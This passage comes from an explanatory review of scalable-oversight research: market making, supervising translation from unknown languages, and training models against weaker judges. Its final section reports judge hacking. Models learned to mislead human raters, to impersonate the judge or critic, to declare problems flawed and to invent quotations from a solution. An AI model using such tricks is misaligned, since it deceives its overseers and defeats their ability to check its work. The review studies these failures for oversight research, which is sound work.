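3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. The last two steps repeat until the prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
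5. The supervisor reads the question and all the arguments, then states a probability.

If p* is the supervisor's final probability and pₜ is the prediction after t arguments, the two models train to minimise these losses:

Predictor's loss = −p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

Adversary's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is lowest when every prediction, including the one it makes before any arguments, equals the supervisor's final answer. The adversary's loss is lower the further its latest argument moves the prediction.

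After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, which answers new questions without any arguments.

Suppose the question is whether a portrait by an unknown artist dates from before 1700. Both models have read the museum's laboratory report, but the supervisor has not.

| Round | Adversary's argument | Prediction before | Prediction after | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
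| 1 | The coat contains Prussian blue, a pigment first made in the early 1700s | 60% | 15% | 0.45 |
| 2 | A restorer added the blue later, over the original paint | 15% | 80% | 0.65 |
| 3 | The frame dates from 1850 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The third argument has no effect because owners often replace frames. The supervisor reads all three arguments and also says 80%. The predictor's loss is 0.59 for its opening 60%, 1.55 for the 15%, and 0.50 for the 80%, which is the lowest loss possible given the supervisor's answer. Training therefore pushes the first two predictions towards 80%. With enough training on such questions, the predictor should learn to allow for the restoration before anyone mentions it, and the point about the pigment would then hardly change its prediction.

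### Why a stable prediction might be well informed

Hubinger's argument comes from prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a share costs 60 cents. A trader who can secretly raise the event's probability to 90% can buy shares for 60 cents that will be worth 90 cents on average. A trader who can lower the probability to 30% can bet against the event, paying 40 cents for shares worth 70. Either way, the average profit is 30 cents a share, which is the size of the shift. If the price stays at 60 cents while many such traders are looking for an opportunity, it probably already reflects anything they could do.

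In market making, the event being predicted is the supervisor's conclusion, and the traders' actions are arguments. The adversary earns a reward by making arguments that move the prediction, so once the prediction is stable, there should be no argument left that would move it. A stable prediction should therefore be close to what the supervisor would think after hearing every argument that matters, including those that nobody made.

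This depends on the adversary being good at finding arguments. A prediction can also stop moving because the adversary has run out of ideas.

Both models must also be short-sighted, each minimizing only its loss at the current step. An adversary that maximized its total reward could drag the exchange out. In the portrait example, moving the prediction from 60% to 15% and then to 80% earns 1.10, while moving it straight to 80% earns only 0.20. Hubinger notes a similar problem with an older proposal by Katja Grace to pay a liar for information that changes one's mind. A liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces and collect a payment for each.

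The loss formulas reward each step separately, but a trained model could still plan ahead. Hubinger proposes that the supervisor, with the predictor's help, inspect both models for signs of planning and penalise any it finds. He thinks this would be easier than the equivalent check in debate, where a debater has to plan within one debate but should not plan across several. The supervisor would then have to work out how far the planning extends, not just whether it occurs.

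### Stable but wrong

Neither formula contains the correct answer. Suppose the supervisor believes that a chemical test settles any question about a painting's age and dismisses any mention of restorers as an excuse. The pigment evidence moves the prediction to 15%, and nothing the adversary says afterwards moves it back. The supervisor then says 15%, so the predictor has perfectly predicted a wrong answer.

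A supervisor can believe some false arguments without ruining the result, as long as each has a correction that the supervisor finds more convincing. Where no such correction exists, more rounds and better models do not help. Hubinger accepts that this could happen and that debate has the same weakness. He hopes that cross-examining saved copies of the adversary, as in the structured physics debates, would expose its lies. Exposing a lie would move the prediction, so the adversary would be rewarded for exposing its own lies. But this works only against arguments that the adversary knows are false, and it does not help if the supervisor refuses to believe the correction.

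One commenter on the proposal suggested a more extreme case, in which the first argument persuades the supervisor not to read the rest. No later argument can then have any effect, so the prediction is stable.

A true answer can also lose because defending it takes too much effort. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no questions to decisions in general. Copies of a model take turns supplying information. At the end, the supervisor estimates how much each piece improved the decision, given everything that came after it, and rewards each copy based on that estimate. This discourages a copy from making a persuasive claim that later information will undermine.

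The paper proves that if every copy plays perfectly, the first copy supplies information that no later copy could profitably challenge. But this need not be the best information available. In one of the paper's examples, an argument that takes little effort to make correctly shows that the supervisor should change course. A second low-effort argument wrongly refutes it, and the reply that would rescue the first takes a great deal of effort. The first copy predicts the refutation and withholds its argument, so the supervisor makes the wrong decision. Similarly, if only a 500-page report could prove that a restorer had added the blue paint, the supervisor might misjudge the portrait. The paper is purely theoretical on this point and reports no experiment.

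The prediction may also never settle. Another commenter imagined a large number of coins, with the supervisor able to look at only one per argument. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 620 of them showing heads, and time for ten arguments. The supervisor counts the heads it has seen and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random and six are heads, the supervisor's final answer is 501. Both models have access to the true number, 620, but the predictor has to predict the supervisor's answer, which is roughly 501. It can't predict which coins the adversary will show, so each new coin moves the prediction by about half a head. The adversary would get no reward if the predictor always gave the true number, so the adversary has a reason to stay unpredictable.

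Hubinger replied that an adversary acting for this reason would not be short-sighted in the sense he intended, because it would be considering how its own habits had shaped the predictor. The commenter doubted that training would produce the kind of adversary Hubinger wanted, and talked about writing a small simulation to find out.

### How it differs from debate

The 2023 survey *Large Language Model Alignment* describes market making as a variant of debate, but market making has only one adversary, which can argue against the point it has just made. The supervisor gives a probability instead of choosing between two speakers, and the developer keeps the predictor, which may never have written an argument.

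Hubinger extends the scheme to open questions by having the predictor give a probability for every answer the supervisor might write. He expects this to be an advantage over debate, because the adversary can argue for any of these answers, while two debaters defend at most two.

The supervisor has a harder job than a debate judge, though. A judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a supervisor in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. To add up 1,000 numbers, two at a time, a debate needs about 10 rounds, halving the list each time as in the count of primes. Market making would need about 1,000 arguments, because the supervisor has no reason to believe an unchecked claim about half the list. In complexity theory terms, debate reaches PSPACE, while this simple form of market making reaches only NP.

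Hubinger's proposed solution was to let the adversary cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. For example, the adversary could cite the predictor's totals for the two halves of the list, and the supervisor would check only that they add up to the answer. If the predictor is right about short lists, this method can make it right about longer ones, much as amplification builds up from easy questions. But early in training the predictor is often wrong, and the supervisor cannot tell. On other subjects, it may also be unclear which question is smaller. The adversary could then defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that answer by citing 8 − 5 = 2.

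### Two tests with prompted models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) describes a small version of the scheme that Cameron Holmes built as a project for an AI alignment course. He showed that openly available language models could fill the required roles. He had not yet implemented the training steps, and he says the work does not evaluate whether the scheme is effective. It therefore provides no evidence about whether market making helps a supervisor who knows less than the model.

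Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) report the only accuracy figures in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted the same model to play both "market maker" and "trader". The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader wrote one sentence intended to raise or lower that probability as much as possible, without making anything up. The market maker then judged again after seeing the trader's arguments. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

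A test of market making used 16 models and five sets of two-option questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The baseline was the market maker's first judgment, before any argument. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
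| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The GPT figure for justice is the average of the five models' results. The paper prints −1.0, which does not match them.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Qwen3-14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did worse on four of the five sets. Most of the Llama models' average gain on TruthfulQA comes from one model, which gained 17 points. Gho and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are real.

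Even the large gains may have little to do with the trader, because a model that gets up to ten chances to reconsider might improve without anyone arguing with it. The experimenters could have tested this by letting the market maker revise its answer the same number of times without a trader. The stopping rule is also so loose that probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 count as stable, although the answer has changed from no to yes.

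Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They do not describe how they ran the debates or give the scores behind this figure, so it is weak evidence.

The larger problem is that the experiment has no supervisor. The market maker answers the question itself instead of predicting someone else's conclusion, and nobody reads the arguments at the end. Gho and colleagues did not train either role, and because one model plays both, neither knows more than the other. They acknowledge that they used identical models, assumed good faith and did not explore deceptive models. They tested whether a model answers better after arguing with itself, so Hubinger's claim about stable predictions remains untested.

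*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a related experiment in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions. Some copies were told to work out the truth and bet against it. The bets were on which answer was correct rather than on what a supervisor would come to believe, so this experiment does not test Hubinger's scheme either.

### What a full test would need

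The experimenters would have to train both models on many questions, using verdicts from supervisors who know less than the models do. Each question needs only one human verdict, at the end, and a weaker model could replace the human in early trials. Questions about common misconceptions, like those Carro and colleagues wrote for their debates, would be particularly useful because they are the most likely to produce a stable wrong answer.

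The results would need at least two scores, one for how closely the predictor's first answer matches the supervisors' conclusions after they read the arguments, and one for how often those conclusions are right. If the predictor came within two points of the supervisors' conclusions but they were right only 60% of the time, the training would have worked but the scheme would have failed as oversight. If the supervisors were right 90% of the time but the predictor did not match them, the arguments would be useful but the model would not have learned to anticipate them.

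An obvious baseline is a predictor trained on the opinions supervisors hold before they read anything. If market making did no better, the adversary would have added nothing. Comparing market making with a debate that requires the same amount of reading would show whether the supervisors' time was better spent judging two sides.

A prediction may settle only because the adversary is too weak to find more arguments. To check whether the prediction is stable, the experimenters could then ask subject experts, or a different model, to look for an argument that changes the supervisors' minds.

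Finally, some test questions should take more rounds to settle than any question in training. A commenter asked Hubinger how the predictor would answer a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" if its supervisor were an educated person in 1690, who might need far longer than any training exchange to reach a settled view. The predictor might predict that person's opinion after the usual number of rounds, or the opinion they would eventually reach. Both kinds of predictor would have behaved the same in training, and Hubinger replied that he couldn't say which one training would produce.

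## Can people supervise translation from a language they do not know?

Someone who cannot read a language cannot directly check a translation from it, however long they study the result. Christiano described an extreme version of this problem in 2020, using Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*.

### Fluent in both languages but not trained to translate

Suppose developers have a lot of English text and a lot of Klingon text, but no translations between them, and nobody speaks both languages. The developers train a language model on all of the text until it is fluent in each language. In some sense the model now understands a Klingon sentence and could express the same idea in English. But it has only learned to continue Klingon text in Klingon and English text in English, so someone still has to train it to translate.

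Some Klingon ideas may have no English equivalent, and Christiano wanted the model to explain these as well as it could. For example, it might explain that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and add that this is uncertain. Methods for learning to translate from unpaired text already existed, but he thought they couldn't produce explanations like this and saw no reason to expect them to use everything the model understood.

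RLHF is hard to use here because a rater who does not know Klingon cannot tell which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is more accurate. The rater can only reward the one that reads better, and a completely false translation can read well. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to translate a sentence from Mandan, a Native American language, and wrote an unrelated scene instead.

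Debate has a different problem, which is that debaters can't break a dispute about a word's meaning into smaller questions. If they disagree about how many primes there are below a million, they can narrow the dispute to whether a single number is prime. But suppose they disagree about whether the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". They can cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh a great many. To interpret each one, the debaters also have to agree on what the rest of the passage means, which may be just as hard.

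The model may not even be able to cite the right passages, just as people who speak Spanish know what its words mean without remembering all the sentences they learned them from. Christiano expected this problem to become common as models learned more from data. For instance, a model might have a well-founded intuition that a business plan will make money but be unable to give its user a reason they can check.

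### Helpers, dictionaries and round-by-round translation

Christiano suggested training a helper model that explains Klingon phrases. People who know no Klingon read its explanations and guess the next word of a real Klingon text. The text shows whether they guessed right, so nobody has to be bilingual. The helper's reward depends on how good the guesses are. People then use the same helper to rate translations, and their ratings train a translator.

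A helper's explanation can improve guesses about the next word without explaining the text. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. To prevent this, the developers would need a way to favour helpers that only explain what terms mean. Christiano thought a crude rule might be good enough for translation, but he had no credible method for harder problems.

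Another commenter suggested a debate over whole dictionaries. Each debater writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge picks a random Klingon passage and decides which dictionary helps more in understanding it. This tests many words at once instead of only *qapla*. Christiano replied that writing full dictionaries for every debate would probably take too much work, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. The judge also needs a standard of helpfulness, and the best one Christiano could think of was how well the judge can predict the next word, which leads back to his own proposal.

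An idea that took less work was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it means…". Christiano objected that the model would at best predict what human researchers would conclude. The commenter then proposed working in rounds, as in amplification. Each round would add the newly possible translations to the English training text and train a new model on it. But nobody could check the translations before adding them, so later models would build on any early mistake, such as a wrong translation of *qapla*.

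Some checks on a translation require no knowledge of the source language. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose one for whale calls, which have no bilingual speakers. The translator handles each turn of a conversation separately. A language model compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that makes more sense. Four turns have 23 other possible orders. If the model picks the original over 20 of them, the translator scores 87%, while one whose output is unrelated to the calls should score about 50%.

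Paradise and colleagues tested this on human languages with little available text and on ten invented languages. They report that the shuffle score agreed closely with a standard score based on correct translations. The method can therefore expose a translator that ignores its input. It is much less useful for checking finer points of meaning, because "great success" and "minor success" would usually fit equally well at the same point in a conversation.

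### An experiment that researchers could run

Real languages have bilingual speakers, so experimenters can turn the thought experiment into a sandwiching test, much like Cotra's English–French example. They would choose a model that is fluent in a language the raters don't know. Bilingual speakers would judge the final translations but wouldn't help the raters.

Raters who do not know the language could still use reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), models translate Kalamang, a Papuan language, using dictionary entries, up to five translated sentences that contain similar words, and a passage from a grammar book. It would be reasonable to give human raters the same material.

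Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, quote a Kalamang sentence that begins *bal se sorat na*, "the dog ate the fish". A word list gives "dog", "fish" and "eat", but the grammar explains that the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. Raters would do something different with a sentence like this under each scheme.

- In iterated amplification, a rater asks one copy of the model what *bal* means and another what *-at* does, then combines the replies into a translation. The model trains to give that translation directly.
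- In debate, one model claims that the dog ate the fish and another that the fish ate the dog. They quote the dictionary and the grammar, and the rater decides who is right.
- In recursive reward modelling, raters first train a helper on a task they can check, such as finding the grammar passage about a particular ending. The helper then points out possible mistakes in full translations, which the raters score.
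- In market making, a rater reads a series of arguments about a proposed translation and states a probability that it is correct. The predictor learns to give that probability in advance.

This sentence would be too easy for a real test, because raters could judge its translation using only the reference books. The experimenters would also need idioms, jokes and words like *qapla*, whose meaning depends on how people use them. A model trained on the bilingual speakers' ratings would show the best achievable result, and one trained on unaided raters' ratings would be the baseline.

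Even then, getting a model that is fluent in Spanish to translate well may be much easier than getting Christiano's model to do so, because the Spanish speaker has read many translations between Spanish and English, while Christiano's model had read none between English and Klingon. Researchers could make the test more realistic by removing translated texts from the training data, which would be expensive, or by inventing a language.

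### Why a good translator can write a poor summary

A 2026 study tested something close to Christiano's helper on 48 invented languages with grammatical rules taken from real ones. A strong model saw 100 phrases from a language with their English translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model had a word list, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

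Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 translated 99% of the new phrases correctly with the 100 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93%. Their summaries differed far more in quality. Google's small Gemma-3-12B model got 43% of the phrases right with Opus's best summary, which was at most 150 tokens long, about the same as its 40% with all 100 examples. Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma about as much as 15 examples did.

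The likely reason is that a model can translate a phrase by comparing it with similar examples, without working out the general rule, whereas a summary has to state the rule correctly. In one of the languages, *donumigine fibativeb mikikerap* means "frog holds bird". The bird comes first, then the frog, then the verb, and *donu-* marks an animal that is acted on. In its summary, Sonnet put the verb second and described *donu-* as marking a singular noun. Opus stated all five rules of this language correctly. Across the 48 languages, the stronger models stated more of the rules, especially the rarer exceptions.

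The summary must also suit the model that reads it. Gemma did better with Opus's summary than with the complete rulebook that had generated the language. It also did better than with a rulebook cut down to the rules Opus had mentioned, so the improvement came from Opus's wording. Past a certain length, longer summaries made Gemma's translations worse. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker model, translated no better with any summary than without one, though it reached 19% with the 100 examples.

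Checking a translation was easier than producing one. The researchers gave the weak models correct translations and incorrect ones that used the right words but broke one grammatical rule. Qwen judged 64% of them correctly with Opus's summary and 51% with only the word list, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma reached 77% with longer summaries, which helped it more than the 100 examples did. This is encouraging because a supervisor only has to judge translations, though Gemma still misjudged nearly a quarter of them with the longer summaries.

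The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples. When the evidence conflicted, Opus often declined to state a word-order rule, while Sonnet kept stating one even when half the examples were wrong. A supervisor who can't read the examples could not tell that Sonnet's rule was unreliable.

The researchers assumed the summariser was trying to help, and did not train one. They suggest rewarding it for the weak model's accuracy, but this requires correct translations, which are not available in Christiano's problem. His next-word test does not need them, but the experiment does not show whether that test would produce honest summaries.

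### How much can anyone learn from a grammar book?

A rater with a grammar book is useful only if the book teaches enough to judge a translation. The best evidence comes from *Machine Translation from One Book*, a 2024 benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues. A model receives a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and has to translate new ones. *Cartridges* (2025) describes Kalamang as having "virtually no web presence", so a model can't have learned much of it beforehand. The benchmark therefore doesn't test a model that knows more than its rater, but it does test what the books can teach.

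At first people seemed to get more from the books than models did. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linguist scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang, while the best model in the original benchmark scored 45.8. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, later scored 59.1.

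Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped with translation. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a stricter version of the score that also reflects word order.

| What the model saw | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
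| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up over 80% of the text, but adding them to the examples did not improve the model's translations into English. They seemed to add 3.6 points when it translated from English, but this gain shrank to 0.7 when the researchers presented the examples more clearly, with a grammatical label for each part of a word. Scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, which explains most of the differences without assuming that the model learned any grammar.

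Aycock and colleagues also criticise the benchmark. It has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the human translator may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Their results on Kalamang come mainly from one 2024 model, and newer models may benefit more from explanations. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* reports that a model trained on artificial examples made from a grammar book did learn to order Kalamang adjectives and nouns correctly.

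Grammar was somewhat more useful for checking sentences. In another test, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some of its words rearranged. It did best when given the book's examples and a long list of grammatical features from a standardised database, scoring up to 3 points higher than with the examples alone and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book. Looking up such features might also help a rater, though a grammatical sentence can still be a wrong translation.

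### A linguist and native speakers

Shaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but little text online. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated English sentences into Kanuri using a dictionary and either a 373-page grammar or just the 2,001 translated sentences in it. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated the same sentences using the dictionary and the grammar.

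Three native speakers translated the same sentences to provide the standard. They then compared pairs of Kanuri translations for fluency without seeing the English. To test accuracy, they translated sentences back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer in meaning to the original. On both scales, 0 means the judges always preferred the native speaker's translation, and 100 means they chose each version half the time.

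| Translator of 102 general sentences | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and whole grammar | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and example sentences | 15 | 29 |
| Linguist with dictionary and whole grammar | 12 | 27 |

The three scored too close together to rank reliably, but all scored far below native speakers. On sentences about health and humanitarian aid, both versions of GPT-4.1 scored 35 for accuracy and under 10 for fluency.

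The linguist was in nearly the same position as a rater who has only reference books. He looked up every word and the relevant grammar, but the judge preferred his version for accuracy in only about 13% of comparisons. Such a rater would probably struggle to supervise a model fluent in Kanuri. However, the linguist had to write Kanuri sentences, and spotting a mistake in someone else's may be easier.

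The study also shows that translation has a less definite ground truth than a multiple-choice exam. The native speakers disagreed about which translations were most natural, partly because of dialect. When one of them translated a sentence about a toad into Kanuri and another translated it back, the result was about a salamander. An experiment on supervision would need several bilingual judges and some allowance for their disagreements.

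### Checking a translation without reading it

In one of the model's failures, advice to stay away from people who shout in public became, when translated back into English, "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed". Anyone who can read English can see that something went wrong, which suggests that translating back could help raters too.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested the idea on 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. The researchers had planted serious errors in half of the translations. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person, once alone and once with help. Bilingual annotators had supplied the correct answers.

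| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| A model's written assessment of the translation | 69.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% |

Every kind of help except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The questions worked significantly better than the written assessment, probably because they let people find discrepancies themselves. The written assessment also led people to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the back-translation and 7.8% for the questions. But people remained worse at recognising bad translations than good ones in every group except the one given written assessments.

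This appears to be the closest anyone has come to the experiment described above. It resembles a single level of recursive reward modelling, but nobody trained a translator on the participants' decisions. There seems to be no published test of a full scheme (amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling or market making) on a language its raters do not know.

The participants also had the advantage of knowing the original language, which Christiano's raters would not know. If a model translated Klingon into English, translating the result back would only give the raters more text they could not read. They could check whether the same words reappear, but this would not catch a mistake that both translators share. If both take *qapla* to mean "minor success", the word will come back unchanged.

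## What happens when models are trained to win over a weaker judge?

Most experiments on these schemes are inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt models to argue, criticise or advise but do not train them on the supervisor's verdicts. The schemes are meant for training, though, and training pushes models towards whatever the supervisor rewards, including what the supervisor rewards by mistake.

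Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any solution that contains the phrase "as verified above", and a model writes that phrase in one solution out of 1,000. In an inference-only test, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so nobody would notice it. But in reinforcement learning, solutions with the phrase earn more reward, so the model writes the phrase more often. If its frequency doubled every 20 training steps, it would appear in nearly every solution after 200 steps. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors is called judge hacking.

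### Training against human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported a similar effect with people. After models were trained to answer questions about QuALITY's stories and to write programs, people accepted more wrong answers from them, although the models had not become more accurate.

Other researchers later inspected the code and found faults that probably exaggerated the effect. During training on the story questions, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, which usually didn't contain the answer, though it could have taken in 4,096. The reward model received none of the story. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer, it could earn more reward only by making its guesses sound convincing. It eventually chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

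Hiding the story from the reward model is defensible because it creates a knowledge gap like the one in the hidden-passage debates. The original researchers also say they wanted to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. But hiding most of the story from the model being trained removes the knowledge that a supervisor is supposed to draw out.

The critics repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model, full stories for both models, and a prompt to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall during training, so the missing text cannot be the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, and they do not dispute that training on human approval gives models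 an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is reasonable evidence that a model will learn to bluff when it has no honest way to earn approval, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Training against a model's approval

Judge hacking is easier to study when the judge is another model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on GSM8K maths problems, using only a judge's judgement of each solution as the reward. When the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained against a judge with 1.5 billion, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%.

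A much more capable judge was harder to fool but still made mistakes that the model could exploit. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the smaller model's accuracy was 33% both before and after training, but the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%. The same judge accepted a solution by the larger model that was right except for the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

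Kenton and colleagues (2026) write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang's results suggest that the judge's skill at telling right from wrong may matter more than the gap between judge and model. The smaller model learned to fool a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the 3-billion judge had the bigger advantage over its model. With only 12 pairs of model and judge, however, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as capable as the models, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are weaker.

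A stricter judge teaches models fewer wrong answers but leads them to withhold answers they know. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports training models on factual questions with four judges. At the judges' default threshold, training taught the models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. At a much stricter threshold, it taught them only about one, but the models withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions.

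Letting the judge reason before it decides does not remove the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges, unlike those trained against ordinary judges, got high scores from a stronger judge that served as the standard. They did so by learning to produce adversarial outputs, text that exploits weaknesses in judges, and these outputs also worked on a widely used benchmark. A trick learned against one judge can therefore fool another, including the one used as ground truth. This matters for future debate experiments because Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for ground truth on tasks without definite answers.

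### The first trained debaters

In debate, the model's opponent has an incentive to point out such tricks to the judge. The first attempts to train debaters used QuALITY's stories, which the judge could not see, and assigned each debater either the right or the wrong answer to defend.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) reported that training debaters to argue against copies of themselves did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first improvement from this kind of training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, one of the researchers said that more skilled debaters made the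 judge more accurate, while more skilled consultants did not.

Both projects are now mainly of historical interest. They measured whether debates became more informative for the judge. Debate training is supposed to teach debaters to give true answers, but these debaters could not learn to do so because the experimenters chose which side each one argued.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of whether debate training produces better answers. In their setup, one model plays two roles.

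1. As the generator, it solves a maths problem.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. In both roles it can reason privately before writing.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

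The researchers trained one network as both generator and critic, while the judge stayed unchanged. The network was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers used the correct answers only for scoring. After training, they kept only the generator's first answer and discarded the critic.

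They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees the solution without a critique, and with training on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the performance gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on the correct answers.

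Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they call this overconfident because the estimate treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The results come from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers, so the ceiling and the 45% figure are both uncertain.

### Why stability matters more than the peak

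Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer.

The baseline's 72.6% is its peak accuracy during training, which the researchers could identify only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see the reward still rising and train past that peak. For that developer, the advantage of debate could be much larger than 2.1 points.

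The baseline generator learned blatant tricks, such as declaring problems flawed, writing in an authoritative tone, and inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the game included a critic, the generator did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

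Such tricks may carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. Models trained on the judge's approval had a smaller gap in reward between new and familiar problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics needed to solve each one.

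Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of the training data went to the generator's role. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing useful. They do not obviously explain the higher peak, but a baseline trained equally slowly would have been a fairer comparison.

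The knowledge gap was also small. The judge was slightly better at the task than the model when training began, and the model led by only eight points when debate peaked. Even then, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its responses to under 50 words. The generator then learned to fool the judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. With this extra round, the generator's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

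The extra round didn't help with the normal judge, much as rebuttals didn't help in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied. Kenton and colleagues think the normal judge was already reliable enough after one critique.

The debates with the weakened judge were not very honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with accusations, some in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details when it had seen a reply, possibly because a reply can expose invented quotations that a judge that writes so little might not check for itself.

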